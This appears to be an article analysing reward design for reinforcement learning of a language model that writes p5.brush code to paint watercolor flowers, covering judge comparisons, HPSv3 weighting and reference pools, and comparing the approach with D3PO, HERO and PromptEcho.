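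In each training step, the language model receives a request for an image, such as a peach hibiscus in watercolor, and writes JavaScript for p5.brush, a drawing library that simulates pigment bleeding into paper. A browser runs the program and saves the picture. A separate judge model compares the picture with two reference paintings, and GRPO updates the language model. As with Janus-Pro, GRPO doesn't have to handle a denoising path.

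The first reward had nine parts and no references. The model's reward leveled off at about 0.65, and every picture was the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. Narreddi found the causes by looking at each part separately:

- Five parts came from models scoring the picture's match to the prompt, recognizability, aesthetics, technique and depth. Together they made up 48% of the reward, but their correlations were between 0.85 and 0.95, so they amounted to one opinion counted five times.
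- Another 32% rewarded programs of about the right length. By step 30 the model had learned this, and that part of the reward no longer distinguished one picture from another.
- HPSv3, the only part that still varied much, counted for 10%.

The judges had also scored pictures from zero to ten, and most scores were near zero. Narreddi and Franz therefore replaced the separate quality scores with one comparison. The judge sees the new picture and the two references and chooses the better hibiscus watercolor. The reward for this part is the share of comparisons the new picture wins.

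To get references, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated pictures one at a time as "love", "okay" or "nope". The resulting pool had 581 paintings, 117 of them in the top group. In the new reward, the comparison counted for 60% and HPSv3 for 30%, and the rest depended on whether the program ran, used the library and had a reasonable length.

The next run reached a score of 0.65 three times faster and kept improving, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The speed is weak evidence because scores from different rewards aren't directly comparable. The clip-art flower also disappeared, which is more convincing.

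Narreddi describes the difficulty of choosing criteria: "Too rigid, and the model converges. Too loose, and the model drifts." His example of criteria that are too rigid is the nine-part reward. An outside reproduction is closer to an example of criteria that are too loose.

### Three versions of the reward

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) repeats the project with published code and data. Four other language models painted the references from photographs of hibiscus flowers and revised them three times after written criticism from a VLM. One person rated the results and kept 178. The judge compared each new picture with four references in both orders, making eight comparisons instead of two. It also received a written description of what to look for, such as translucent washes and soft edges.

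The model learned nothing in the first several runs, and changing the reward made no difference, mainly because the learning rate was too low. Three later runs with a higher learning rate tested different mixtures of the judge and HPSv3.

| Weight on judge | Weight on HPSv3 | Steps | Average reward, first to last third | Part of the gain from good paintings getting better | Paint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
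| 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 → 0.71 | 0.03 | barely changed |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.13 → 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.23 |

With HPSv3 alone, the model mostly learned to avoid nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. Once a picture had a stem and petals around a center, adding pigment raised the score only a little. Almost any recognizable flower scored well, yet the paintings converged more than in either other run, mostly on the same colors. This run was also the shortest, so training time may explain some of the difference.

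Adding the judge improved the best paintings. For the model trained with the most weight on the judge, the Hugging Face page *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* reports that the judge's part of the reward rose from 0.36 to 0.70. But the paintings within every run still looked alike, and nobody has tested whether the judge gives the same answer twice. Its scores also depended on which references it happened to sample. In one case, the reward fell by half a point between consecutive steps, although the paintings looked about equally good.

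### What the reference pool can teach

Hugging Face describes the judge's score as the curator's taste, because the pool is the judge's only standard. That is probably too strong, since the judge never receives the ratings and picks the winning picture by its own preferences. Suppose it assigns every picture a hidden quality value and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula.

Two new pictures with qualities of 1 and 0.5 would win 73% and 62% of the time against a reference with a quality of 0, and 12% and 8% of the time against a reference with a quality of 3. The first picture scores higher in both cases. If the judge works like this, changing the reference pool changes how hard it is to win but never which of two pictures scores higher. The judge's training and the written description would determine that ranking.

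A real VLM sees the reference images beside the new picture and may reward resemblance to them, in which case the generator would learn the curator's taste. Hugging Face's three successful runs can't show whether this happens, because they all used the same reference pool. Training with two pools chosen by people with opposite tastes would settle the question.

The example explains one of Hugging Face's changes. Narreddi had drawn references only from the top group, but Hugging Face drew half of its references from the "okay" group so that a weak early model would sometimes win. In the example, the two pictures' chances of winning differ by only 4 percentage points against a very good reference, compared with 11 against an easy one.

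### Where human taste enters

| Method | Human judgments for the new criterion | Where people's preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 5,000 to 40,000 per task | choices during training |
| HERO | 512 or 1,152 per prompt | good, bad and best labels during training |
| PromptEcho | none | choice of images to caption; the VLM's own training |
| Narreddi and Franz | 1,664 ratings | reference pool, judge, HPSv3, drawing library |
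| Hugging Face | ratings that yielded 178 references | the same, plus a written description |

PromptEcho comes closest to using no data, since it needs neither human ratings of images nor target images for the generator. It can do without them because it doesn't try to measure aesthetic preference. The watercolor projects need little data of their own, but they still depend on a dataset of a million comparisons through HPSv3, which supplies 30% of the reward even in the version that relies most on the judge. Much of the watercolor look also comes from the library. Hugging Face allowed the model to use only 10 of the library's 47 functions, because the others would have spoiled the effect.

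Among the methods that learn from a person's preferences, HERO comes closest to teaching a new criterion without a large preference dataset. It needs no outside images and no scorer trained on other people's preferences, only one person to judge 512 images. However, those judgments cover only one prompt. Repeating the process for a thousand unrelated prompts would take 512,000 judgments, almost as many as the choices used to train PickScore.
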